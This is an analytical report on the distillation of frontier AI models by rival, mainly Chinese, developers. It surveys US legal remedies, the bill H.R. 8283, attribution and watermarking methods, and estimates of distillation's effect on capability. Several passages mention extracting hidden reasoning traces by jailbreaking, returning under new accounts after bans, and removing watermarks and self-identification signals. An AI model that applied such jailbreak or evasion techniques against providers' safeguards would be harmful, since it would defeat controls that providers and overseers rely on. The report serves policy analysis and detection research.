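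Hidden reasoning traces are the best candidate for trade secret protection, because the provider clearly tries to keep them secret and a distiller has to extract them through jailbreaking. The distiller would argue that it was reverse engineering a product, which the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act expressly permits. But the same statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of getting a secret, so using false identities weakens this defence.

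A provider might also argue that a large collection of its model's answers is a trade secret, even if each answer is public. An appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2020, in a case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a quote from the company's website, but the defendants had used a program to collect millions of them, and the court held that this could amount to taking the underlying database. A distiller's collection is less like a copy of the original, because no number of answers can reproduce the model's weights.

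### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute, covers people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he broke the rules on why he could use it. A customer who is entitled to use Claude and trains a model on its answers seems to be in quite a similar position.

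A distiller that comes back after a ban faces greater legal risk. Facebook told a company, Power Ventures, to stop accessing its site and blocked the company's IP addresses. Power Ventures switched to new addresses, and in 2016 an appeals court held that it had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Extraction campaigns that replace banned accounts with new ones do much the same thing. However, a company that sues under the Act can recover mainly the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion, which would be small compared with the value of a competing model.

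The table applies these claims to the main ways of getting a model's answers. It leaves out copyright claims, which would probably fail in every case. The ratings are rough because courts have had little chance to apply these rules to distillation.

| How the distiller got the answers | Contract | Trade secrets | Computer fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account in its own name | Clear breach, uncertain remedy | Weak | Weak |
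| Accounts under false names | Same, if the provider can identify the distiller | Possible for hidden reasoning | Uncertain |
| New accounts after a ban | Same | Possible for hidden reasoning | Fairly strong |
| A stolen API key | Weak, since the thief may have accepted no terms | Possible for hidden reasoning | Strong |
| Transcripts bought from a transfer station | Only for inducing a breach | Weak | Weak against the buyer |
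| Conversations posted online | None | None | None |

Providers have been slow to test their terms in court. Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms, and that developers had only suspended some accounts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A provider that sued and lost would show other distillers that its terms are unenforceable, which is a good reason to ask the government for help instead.

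### The White House memorandum

NSTM-4, the memo that Michael Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026, was the White House's first formal response. In it, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the administration promises to tell US developers about foreign extraction attempts, help them coordinate with one another, work with them on best practices, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. The memo imposes no penalties and, as Defense One (2026) points out, names no companies.

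### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has considered going further. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, on 15 April. Its central term is a "model extraction attack", which means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to train or improve another model. The querying also has to meet at least one of these conditions:

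- It gets around access controls, identity checks or country restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to train another model.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and coordination, or from how well their timing matched another model's development. Anthropic published this kind of evidence about MiniMax.

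The government would have 180 days to determine which foreign companies have carried out such attacks. It would have to publish their names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The President could then choose whether to block their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions.

A committee of officials would also vote on whether to put attackers on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The vote would have to take place within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but it would cover only attacks that happen after the 180-day assessment is complete. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover about a month of attacks and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. The Commerce Department could still list the companies behind those campaigns under its existing powers.

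The bill also covers transfer stations, because it applies to foreign businesses that knowingly supply accounts to "entities of concern", which include any foreign person in China. A station could therefore face sanctions even if all its customers were ordinary programmers. A service that only disguises people's location so they can express themselves freely online would be exempt.

Supporters see the bill partly as a complement to chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that it closes a loophole through which China distills US models instead of training its own. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). In June, Huizenga offered the proposal again as an amendment to a larger bill, this time with the Commerce Department rather than the State Department in charge of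 the assessment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026).

The bill does not seem to have become law. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package, but did not mention H.R. 8283. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that the proposal could still find support in the new Congress.

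### The AI Cyber Defense Act

A Republican and a Democrat introduced a milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, it would have the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to start within 180 days of the bill becoming law but would have no deadline for finishing. The bill went to the House science committee.

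The bill contains no penalties for distillation, but its definition could matter if other rules relied on it. A definition based on the use of false identities would exclude most academic work, while one based on training a model on another model's outputs would not. The companies with the most to gain from a broad definition would be among those helping to write it.

### The Entity List

US companies need a licence to send goods, software or technology to a company on the Entity List, and the government usually refuses to grant one. In April the House committee on China urged lawmakers to have the Commerce Department consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the list. It also recommended referring distillation cases to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times.

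An interagency committee had already approved adding DeepSeek to the list in 2025, before Anthropic's accusations. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the administration held back that listing and more than 100 others to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of helping China's military and trying to obtain restricted chips through shell companies, so distillation was probably not the main reason for the approval. By June the government had gone eight months without adding anyone to the list, the longest gap in more than a decade.

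In November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six others to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips. Hansen was still calling for Chinese distillers to be listed that month, so the government very likely has not yet listed any company for distillation.

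### How far US penalties reach

A US court can order a Chinese company to pay damages, but if the company has no US property, the provider must ask a court in China or elsewhere to enforce the order. Chinese courts have enforced few US judgments. It is easier to use US law against a company that does business in the United States. In 2024 a US appeals court largely upheld an award of hundreds of millions of dollars to Motorola against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker that had taken Motorola's trade secrets. The award covered radios sold in other countries because Hytera had also promoted them in the United States.

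Sanctions work mainly by deterring others from dealing with the target. Under H.R. 8283, blocking would apply to property in the United States or held by Americans, and anyone who broke the rules would face IEEPA's civil and criminal penalties. US banks and cloud companies would have to stop serving the blocked company, and many foreign banks would probably do the same to protect their access to dollars. This would hurt Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York, much more than a small developer that earns its money in China.

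An Entity List entry is weaker. It restricts what Americans send to the listed company, but the chips that matter most to an AI developer already need a licence for export to China. A listing also doesn't stop Americans from using the company's models.

Neither measure can recall weights that a company has already published. The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology argues, in an analysis cited by Just Security, that capabilities extracted by a few Chinese developers spread to others through open-weight releases and published techniques. Penalties against named companies would not easily reach the developers who learn from those releases.

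The threat of penalties may still change a company's behaviour before it publishes anything. A developer that hopes to sell abroad or list its shares on a foreign exchange has reason to stay off a public list of attackers, even one that carries no automatic sanctions. Just Security argues that the President's freedom to withhold sanctions is useful because the government can offer not to impose them if the campaigns end. However, the threat is less credible after the government approved DeepSeek's listing but did not act on it for months.

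### Private terms as a basis for sanctions

Critics of H.R. 8283 object most to the condition about breaking a provider's terms. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, describes their argument that terms differ between companies and can change often, so a federal sanction that depends on them has no fixed boundary. Critics would instead require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the list, because the government might otherwise just repeat what AI companies tell it.

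The objection is strong. Suppose a French startup opens an OpenAI account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a small chatbot on the answers. It has deceived nobody, but if OpenAI's terms specifically forbid this training, the startup has carried out a "model extraction attack" under H.R. 8283. The bill counts any foreign company that does so as an entity of concern, wherever it is based. OpenAI could also make more of its customers attackers by rewriting its terms. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislators, rather than companies using private terms, decide which uses of AI to restrict. H.R. 8283 would be legislation, but because its definition of an attack depends on companies' terms, it leaves much of the decision to them.

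Just Security's point about discretion partly answers this concern, since a President is unlikely to freeze the startup's property. But the bill requires the list to be published, and a startup that the US government calls an attacker could lose customers and investors even without sanctions. The narrower definition would still cover the campaigns that Anthropic described, which used thousands of false accounts. Neither version clearly covers a company that only buys transcripts, because the bill's definition concerns querying a model, which the buyer doesn't do.

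### Researchers and open models

Lambert's objection to the phrase "distillation attack" also applies to legislation, since a rule against distillation itself would threaten work such as the Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models. H.R. 8283 would not apply to Olmo or, despite Musk's admission, to xAI, because entities of concern must be foreign. A university group in Zurich or Toronto that did the same work as Olmo would not be exempt unless the provider's terms allowed it.

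The bill's supporters can cite a passage that calls authorized training a legitimate research method, but "authorized" there means permitted by the provider. The critics whom 何 describes want an explicit exemption for open-source development and safety research.

Sanctions on Alibaba could also harm American researchers indirectly, because many of the student models in the controlled experiments were versions of Qwen, which Alibaba lets anyone download. If the United States blocked Alibaba's property, Just Security expects that US companies with products built on Chinese open-weight models would face hard questions, and universities would probably face similar ones. The government could issue general licences that allow such uses to continue, and Just Security recommends planning for this before imposing sanctions.

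### Whether the complainants did the same thing

The US developers trained their models on other people's work, often without permission. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) quotes Henderson and Lemley as seeing "a certain hypocrisy" in calling this fair use and then trying to stop others from doing the same. Besides the authors' lawsuit that Anthropic settled, Lichtenberg cites a case over the company's use of text from Reddit.

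The developers' best reply is that extraction campaigns involve fraud, such as the use of false identities or stolen payment cards, while reading a public web page does not. This is a good reason to punish the fraud, but the contrast is weaker if Anthropic took books from pirate libraries, as book authors have complained.

The reply does not work against a distiller that used its own name and broke only the clause on competing models. The developer is then claiming a right to control what others learn from its model's text, while denying that right to the people whose text it used to train the model. The distiller's lawyers would quote the developer's own fair-use arguments in court.

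## How to tell whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs

A provider that sues a distiller for breaking its terms has to show that the distiller trained a particular model on the provider's outputs. This is called attribution, and it relies on the provider's records of who sent which prompts and on signs in the suspect model's behaviour that it learned from the provider's model.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

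Account records can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not what it did with them. It may have trained its next model on them, compared them with its own model's answers, passed them on to customers, or thrown them away after a small experiment. Any training happens on the company's own computers, where Anthropic can't see it.

A test of the finished model may show that it learned from text like Claude's, but not how its developer got that text. The developer might have collected it through fake accounts, downloaded it with the rest of the web, or trained on the output of another model that had learned from Claude.

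### Models that call themselves Claude

The best-known sign of distillation is output that identifies the model as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert thinks Chinese models identify themselves as Claude because they were fine-tuned on Claude's text, which teaches a model groups of tokens that often occur together. He adds that a model trained without Claude's reasoning would be less likely to do this.

*Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models identify themselves as a rival's product. The researchers started with 50 prompts about a model's identity and used a program to rewrite them repeatedly until the model stopped giving its official answer. GPT-4o-mini then compared the replies with the facts. The strict score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model or company's product. The researchers checked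 samples of these cases by hand and found that at least 96% had been flagged correctly.

| Model | Strict score, base model | Strict score, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 0.288 | 0.082 |

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 and R1 scored 0.29, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never gave a suspicious reply. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation than finished ones. A simpler explanation is that base models learn from web pages, where people have posted many chatbot conversations. Meta's larger Llama base model misidentified itself more often than DeepSeek-V3 did, so a high score is poor evidence that anyone distilled a rival on purpose.

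Bayes' rule shows how much a wrong name should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(calls itself Claude | distilled) / P(calls itself Claude | not distilled)

Suppose a model distilled from Claude uses the name "Claude" with probability 0.6, and a model not distilled from it does so with probability 0.3. Seeing a model use the name then doubles the odds that it was distilled from Claude. Someone who started at 50% should move to 67%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 33%.

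The probability that a model that wasn't distilled would give this reply matters most. If it were 0.01, the reply would turn even odds of distillation into 60 to 1. It may well have been that low before chatbot text filled the web, but it probably isn't now. Asking the same model a hundred times doesn't help much, because all hundred replies come from the same training data.

### Similarity of style and wording

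Lee and colleagues also had a language model judge how closely other models' responses resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, close to the 4.24 of an earlier version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 scored 3.63 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74. To check the method, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the test data, and its score rose with each pass. Copying therefore raises the score, but a high score doesn't prove copying, because two good solutions to a maths problem will look alike whoever wrote them. The researchers also couldn't work out a false-alarm rate, because they had no group of models known to be independent.

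In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, each on text from one of five teacher models, and then tried to work out which teacher each copy had learned from. Because they had trained these students themselves, they could check their answers. Similarity in wording was almost useless for identifying the teacher. On one set of science questions, students of Llama3-8B wrote text slightly closer to that of Llama3-70B than to their real teacher's. Comparing how well each teacher could predict the student's text was also unreliable.

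Grammatical patterns worked better. The researchers labelled each word with its part of speech and looked for common sequences of four, such as article, adjective, noun, preposition ("a quiet film about"). A simple classifier using these patterns identified the right teacher in about 50 to 70% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing. This is well above chance, but still wrong at least three times in ten. The classifier also has to choose one of the five teachers, so it would pick one even for a student trained on none of them.

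In August 2026, Panfilov and colleagues compared Claude Opus's reasoning with that of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In one published example, they gave Kimi K3 the first sentence of Opus's reasoning about a physics problem. Kimi K3 then began its answer with the same heading and almost the same two sentences as Opus. The similarity is striking, but it may partly reflect the problem's textbook method, which the borrowed sentence had already pointed Kimi K3 towards.

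### Comparing a model with its own predecessor

A model may find a teacher's text predictable simply because the text is easy to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, deal with this by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself, or with another model from the same family. For each candidate teacher they calculate

score = average log probability under the suspect − average log probability under the earlier model

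for each token of the teacher's text. Suppose the suspect's average for R1's text is −0.8 and its predecessor's was −1.2, a gain of 0.4. For Claude's text, the averages are −0.95 and −1.1, a gain of 0.15. R1 is then the likelier teacher, by a margin of 0.25.

Rawat and colleagues trained 19 student models on text from three known teachers, and the method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. The signal appeared after only 32 training examples. The method also picked R1 out of ten candidates for seven public models known to have learned from R1.

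Picking the most likely teacher from a list of models is easier than deciding whether any of them taught the model. The test identifies a teacher only if the leading candidate's margin exceeds a threshold on two separate sets of questions. To measure false positives, the researchers removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the test identified another model as the teacher.

| Students tested | True teacher detected | Wrong teacher blamed |
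|---|---|---|
| Own students, threshold set using the same teachers | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Own students, threshold set using other teachers | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 |
| Public models distilled from R1 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |

The middle row is closest to a real dispute over a new teacher model. In that row, a positive result is only 2.6 times as likely when the accusation is right as when it is wrong, which is little better than the ratio from the invented figures for models that call themselves Claude. Even a test that made no errors in 19 trials could have a true error rate of up to about 15%.

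The test also needs the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues gave the test only R1's final answers, it never identified R1. Outsiders therefore can't use it reliably to tell whether a model was trained on outputs from Claude or GPT, whose traces are hidden, although Anthropic and OpenAI could run it for their own models. Teachers that don't write long traces are also harder to detect. The test detected only one of the seven students of Llama 3.3, but all twelve students of the two reasoning models.

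### Testing a model on logged questions

A provider that has identified a distiller's accounts knows which questions the distiller asked. In *Poster*, a short conference paper, Chen and Du (2026) used these questions to test a suspect model. They trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning about 500 questions, and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured how well each copy and the suspect predicted Qwen's reasoning, and checked which group the suspect resembled more.

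A single question says little, because the two groups overlap heavily. Adding up the evidence from all 500 separated them completely. The result is a p-value, the probability that a model from the independent group would score at least as high as the suspect:

p = (1 + number of independent copies that score at least as high) / (number of independent copies + 1)

With 50 independent copies, p can't fall below 1/51, or about 0.02. Reaching 0.001 would take 999 copies, which nobody could afford for a frontier model. The test also assumes that the auditor can imitate the suspect model's training, and that the suspect model was trained on the logged questions. Because the independent copies learned only from reference answers, the test might also wrongly flag a model trained on a third chatbot's reasoning.

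*Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to check whether a model was trained on particular questions. When a distilled model answers a question from its training data, it generates more tokens with a probability close to 1 than when it answers other questions. But many companies train on the same public questions, so this method doesn't show whose answers the model learned.

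### Watermarks that survive training

A provider can make attribution easier by watermarking its model's text. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random quarter of the vocabulary, called the "green" tokens, and the model becomes more likely to pick these. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it because more than a quarter of the text's tokens are green.

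Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, showed that a student picks up a faint version of this preference. To test for it, the provider runs its own watermarked text through the student and counts how many of the student's predicted next tokens are green. If the student never learned from watermarked text, each prediction has a 25% chance of being green, so the probability of at least G green tokens out of N is

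p = Σ C(N, g) × 0.25^g × 0.75^(N−g), summed from g = G to N

If 27% of tokens are green, p is about 0.37 in a sample of 100 tokens, which is no evidence of copying, but about 2 in a million in a sample of 10,000. The test must count each combination of tokens only once and skip those the student has just read, since it may be repeating them. Without these precautions, Sander and colleagues got p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had never seen watermarked text.

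The table shows how much of the student's fine-tuning data had to be watermarked for p to fall below 1 in 100,000.

| What the provider has | Student's weights available | Only the student's text available |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the text it sold to the distiller | 1% or less | 1% |
| No such records | 5% | about 10% |

Ma and colleagues had less success with this kind of watermark on maths. The watermark lowered the teacher's accuracy from 89% to 71%, and they couldn't detect it in two Llama students. But they asked each student at most 20 questions, whereas Sander and colleagues scored hundreds of thousands of tokens.

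Their own watermark is an arbitrary association, such as "zephyr = 42" (an invented example), which a rewriting model inserts into 10% of the reasoning traces. The provider later gives the student model the first half of the association and checks whether it supplies the second. With 20 questions, they detected the watermark in at least 99% of trials on each of three students, with false alarms in at most 2%. But these trials repeated the test on the same few models, so they don't show how often the test would wrongly flag other models that weren't trained on the provider's outputs. A provider that hides its model's reasoning would have to put the association in answers or summaries, where customers might notice it.

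### Other routes to the same traces

A tiny p-value on a watermark test rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the rival deliberately copied the model. If customers post watermarked answers online and a rival's web crawler collects them, the rival's model may test positive even though the rival never opened an account.

Shared datasets cause the same problem. Two companies that fine-tune on the same public collection of R1's traces will produce models that resemble R1 and each other. An intermediate model is even harder to rule out. If company A distills Claude and publishes its weights, company B can train on A's model and pick up some of Claude's habits without sending Anthropic any requests.

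Rawat and colleagues had this problem when they tested models whose history is unknown. Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked most like R1. Alibaba could have trained it on R1's outputs, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version, and R1's weights were public. R1 showed signs of both o1 and the QwQ preview. OpenAI's gpt-oss models looked most like R1 and the QwQ preview, though it would be surprising if OpenAI had trained them on those models' outputs. Rawat and colleagues suggest that o1 may have influenced all these models, but they had no suitable earlier version of gpt-oss for comparison and call the result highly uncertain.

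The evidence about o1 comes partly from its unusually frequent use of special characters. On a test for this trait, students trained on o1's text had a gap of 0.06 to 0.07, unrelated models had a gap of up to 0.04, and R1 had a gap of 0.94. R1's gap is so far above that of known students that it suggests the test also measured something else, perhaps the large difference between R1 and the much older DeepSeek model used for comparison. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research, so an independent replication would be useful.

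### Removing the signals

A model calling itself by a rival's name is the easiest sign to remove. The developer can delete "Claude" from the training data or teach the model its proper name afterwards. In Lee and colleagues' results, instruction training lowered the largest Qwen2.5 model's score for misidentifying itself from 0.211 to zero, but it wouldn't have removed anything else the model had learned.

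Watermarks last longer. When Sander and colleagues further fine-tuned a student model on human-written text, the typical p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence that the student was trained on watermarked text. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models trained to write watermarked text lose the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. The two findings are compatible because a watermark too faint to detect in ordinary output can still be detected over many thousands of tokens.

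Paraphrasing weakened the signal in Chen and Du's test, especially when a different model did it. The test still flagged every student, but it used only 20 independent copies for comparison, so the p-values could not go below about 0.05. By contrast, Ma and colleagues found that paraphrasing made their association easier to detect. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their test would identify as the source if one model wrote the data and another rewrote it. *TraceForge* (2026) claims that having a permitted model write the final answers removes "the provenance question", but offers no detection test to support this.

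These experiments mostly test student models soon after fine-tuning. The biggest gap is that nobody has shown how much of a teacher's signal remains after the extensive reinforcement learning that usually follows.

### Suspicion, balance of probabilities or proof

A model that gives the wrong name for itself or writes in a familiar style justifies only further investigation. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and meeting that standard takes several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. Suppose account records show that a company collected millions of answers shortly before it released a model. Companies rarely pay for text they don't use, so someone might put the odds that it trained on them at 4 to 1. If a test of the model then doubles the odds, they rise to 8 to 1, or about 89%. That would be enough for a civil claim, but most people would want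 stronger evidence before convicting anyone of a crime.

Watermarks can come close to proving that a model learned from a provider's text, if the provider marked the text beforehand, but they don't show how the text reached the model. To show that too, the provider could in principle put a different secret association between words in its answers to each suspicious account. If the rival's model later completed an association that only one account had received, it would be unlikely to have learned it from web text or public datasets, unless the account holder had published or sold the answers.

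Without such a mark, the most direct proof is the suspected company's own training data. A US court can order a company to hand over that data during a lawsuit, but the order would be hard to enforce in China, as would an award of damages.

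## How much distillation has contributed to rival frontier models

Even with proof that a rival trained on a provider's outputs, it would be unclear how much the training helped. Finding out would require estimating how much later the rival's model would have appeared without those outputs, or how much weaker it would have been on the same date.

The effect of distillation can be measured as a gain in capability or as time saved, and one can be roughly converted into the other. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Moonshot's models improve by about 13.8 points a year on this index. At that rate, a one-point gain takes about 26 days. If training on Claude's text added three points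 to a Moonshot model, Moonshot would have needed another 2.6 months to reach the same score without it.

The answer also depends on what Moonshot would have done without Claude. It could have bought answers from GPT, used an open-weight teacher or paid experts to write solutions. If these are nearly as good, losing Claude might delay Moonshot by a few weeks, even if distillation as a whole saves it a year. People who argue about the effect often don't say whether they mean the effect of distilling Claude or of distillation as a whole.

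### Why nobody can measure it directly

The obvious way to measure distillation's contribution is to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the US think tank CNAS, explains that outsiders can't do this because they lack the developer's base model, its training data and the distilled text, which is scattered across several US providers. At full scale, the training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

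Comparing finished models doesn't show how much distillation contributed to them. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to US ones on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain this if programming is easier to extract. But a company with few chips could also produce the same results by using them for skills that customers pay for.

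The closest thing to a published comparison comes from DeepSeek, whose large model reached 77.9% on the 2024 AIME by reinforcement learning alone. The finished R1, which was also trained on example solutions, scored 79.8%, so the examples added about two points on competition maths, whatever their source. This is decent evidence that R1 could have become good at maths without a teacher's reasoning traces. It is weaker evidence about writing or agent work, and both versions started from V3, whose general training may have included ChatGPT's text.

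### The case for a large effect

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They say it significantly shortens development times and lowers costs, but give no figure for either. OpenAI and Anthropic pushed hard for the investigation, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). In 2025, the House committee on China concluded that DeepSeek "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to create R1, according to Mahmood's (2026) testimony to the committee. That finding does not establish how much DeepSeek benefited.

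CNAS makes the best published case that the benefit is large. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's text gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, and the developer can then include the improved model's solutions in the next model's general training. A small head start could grow this way over several generations, and other Chinese developers could learn from the models the first developer publishes.

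CNAS also argues that the companies, which are technically skilled and compete fiercely, would be unlikely to keep distilling if it didn't benefit them. But this shows only that the benefit exceeds the cost. The text from the two largest February campaigns probably cost less than 10 million dollars, and a large developer might well pay that to release a model three weeks sooner.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to quantifying the effect. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models did as well on GPQA Diamond as models whose general training used several times as much computing. On a maths test, they matched models that used more than a hundred times as much. Epoch AI distrusts results that vary so much between tests, so it also looked for evidence from broader sets of tests. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on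 a sixth as many tokens, although distillation was only one part of its recipe. Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation can reduce the computing needed by several times, but probably not by ten times. By comparison, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

To turn such a saving into time, suppose that the leading companies' effective computing, counting both more chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year. A g-fold saving is then worth

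months = 12 × log g / log 10

A threefold saving would be worth 5.7 months and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. The tenfold growth rate is an assumption. These figures are probably too high if the rival lost access only to US models, because it could still use text from its own models and open-weight teachers.

According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese companies are close behind US ones because of talent, gaps in the chip controls and distillation. The paper estimates that the US leads by "at least several months" and that action on both chips and distillation might extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, but it doesn't estimate how much each would contribute. Anthropic wants both policies, so it has little reason to separate their effects.

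### The case for a modest effect

Lambert thinks distillation helps most in a field that is new to the company and matters less as reinforcement learning grows. He also doubts that anyone could easily measure its contribution to the Chinese companies' models as a time gap.

Beren Millidge, a developer at Zyphra, thinks that cutting off access to US models would not greatly hamper Chinese developers. A company without a teacher model can have its own model attempt each problem many times, then fine-tune it on the successful attempts. That takes more computing, but he writes on beren that getting the first successes is rarely what holds a company back. The harder problems are building varied environments, handling graders' mistakes, and stopping the model from cheating the graders. Claude's answers to maths questions don't solve any of these. Zyphra also trains on other models' text, so Millidge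 has some interest in defending the practice, but his technical argument agrees with Lambert's.

Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers, sees distillation as a quick fix for missing data. China has no equivalent of Scale AI or Mercor, US companies that pay experts to write and check training examples. CNAS cites much the same fact as evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation. Xu replies on Interconnected that a data industry is easy to start and would appear if developers needed it. He therefore expects losing access to distillation to be a temporary setback. The disagreement is about how long the setback would last, and neither side offers an estimate. If it took a year to find and train enough experts, the setback would be longer than the current US lead on most measures.

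Xu also expected independent companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because Alibaba and Xiaomi have data from their other businesses. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi of distillation, and its count for Alibaba is by far the largest. Claude's answers evidently still had some value to Alibaba, even though it had plenty of its own data.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators in April that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers stay close but is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason they do (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). She thought several other factors were at least as important, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. Her view may be the most defensible summary of the public evidence.

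### What DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollars left out

The agencies say that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek would have paid for that data, the omission is small. According to CNAS, Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning set had about 6.4 billion tokens. Buying all of them at $20 per million would have cost $128,000, or about 2% of the quoted figure. That figure is also for V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

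DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 also excludes research, a much larger omission that DeepSeek disclosed. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of the research and development computing at MiniMax and Z.ai. If DeepSeek is similar, the research behind V3 cost more than the final run, and the total was above 11 million dollars.

The agencies' argument is stronger if they mean what the data would have cost to produce. Olmo 3's developers used 4.9 million GPU hours to generate examples, which would cost nearly $10 million at an assumed $2 an hour. Buying text can therefore save a developer far more than the text's price. But this supports the agencies' complaint only if DeepSeek used text from US models instead of generating its own, and the agencies have published no evidence of how much it used.

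### Measuring the February campaigns against a training set

Lambert's estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange makes it possible to compare each February campaign with a complete fine-tuning set.

| Company | Exchanges | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's set (6.4 billion) | Compared with Olmo 3's set (20 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 23–59% | 8–19% |
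| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 5–13 times | 2–4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 20–51 times | 7–16 times |

Lambert calls DeepSeek's exchanges negligible and suspects they came from a small team that most of the company knew nothing about. "Negligible" is a little too strong by volume alone, since the same amount of text could have filled a quarter to a half of R1's fine-tuning set. But some of the exchanges were used for grading or for rewriting politically sensitive answers, and neither would have taught a student model much reasoning.

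CNAS divides the total among the three companies and says each share would still exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. An equal share would be 8 to 21 times the size of R1's set, or about one order of magnitude. But the campaigns were uneven, and DeepSeek, which made R1, collected less text than R1's set contains.

The amount a company extracts through distillation is a poor guide to how good its model will be. Lambert acknowledges that MiniMax collected enough to improve a model's fine-tuning substantially, but MiniMax is not among the four leading Chinese developers whose progress scaling01's article tracks. Moonshot collected about a quarter as many exchanges and later released the strongest Chinese model. MiniMax may have had too little computing power to make good use of the text it collected.

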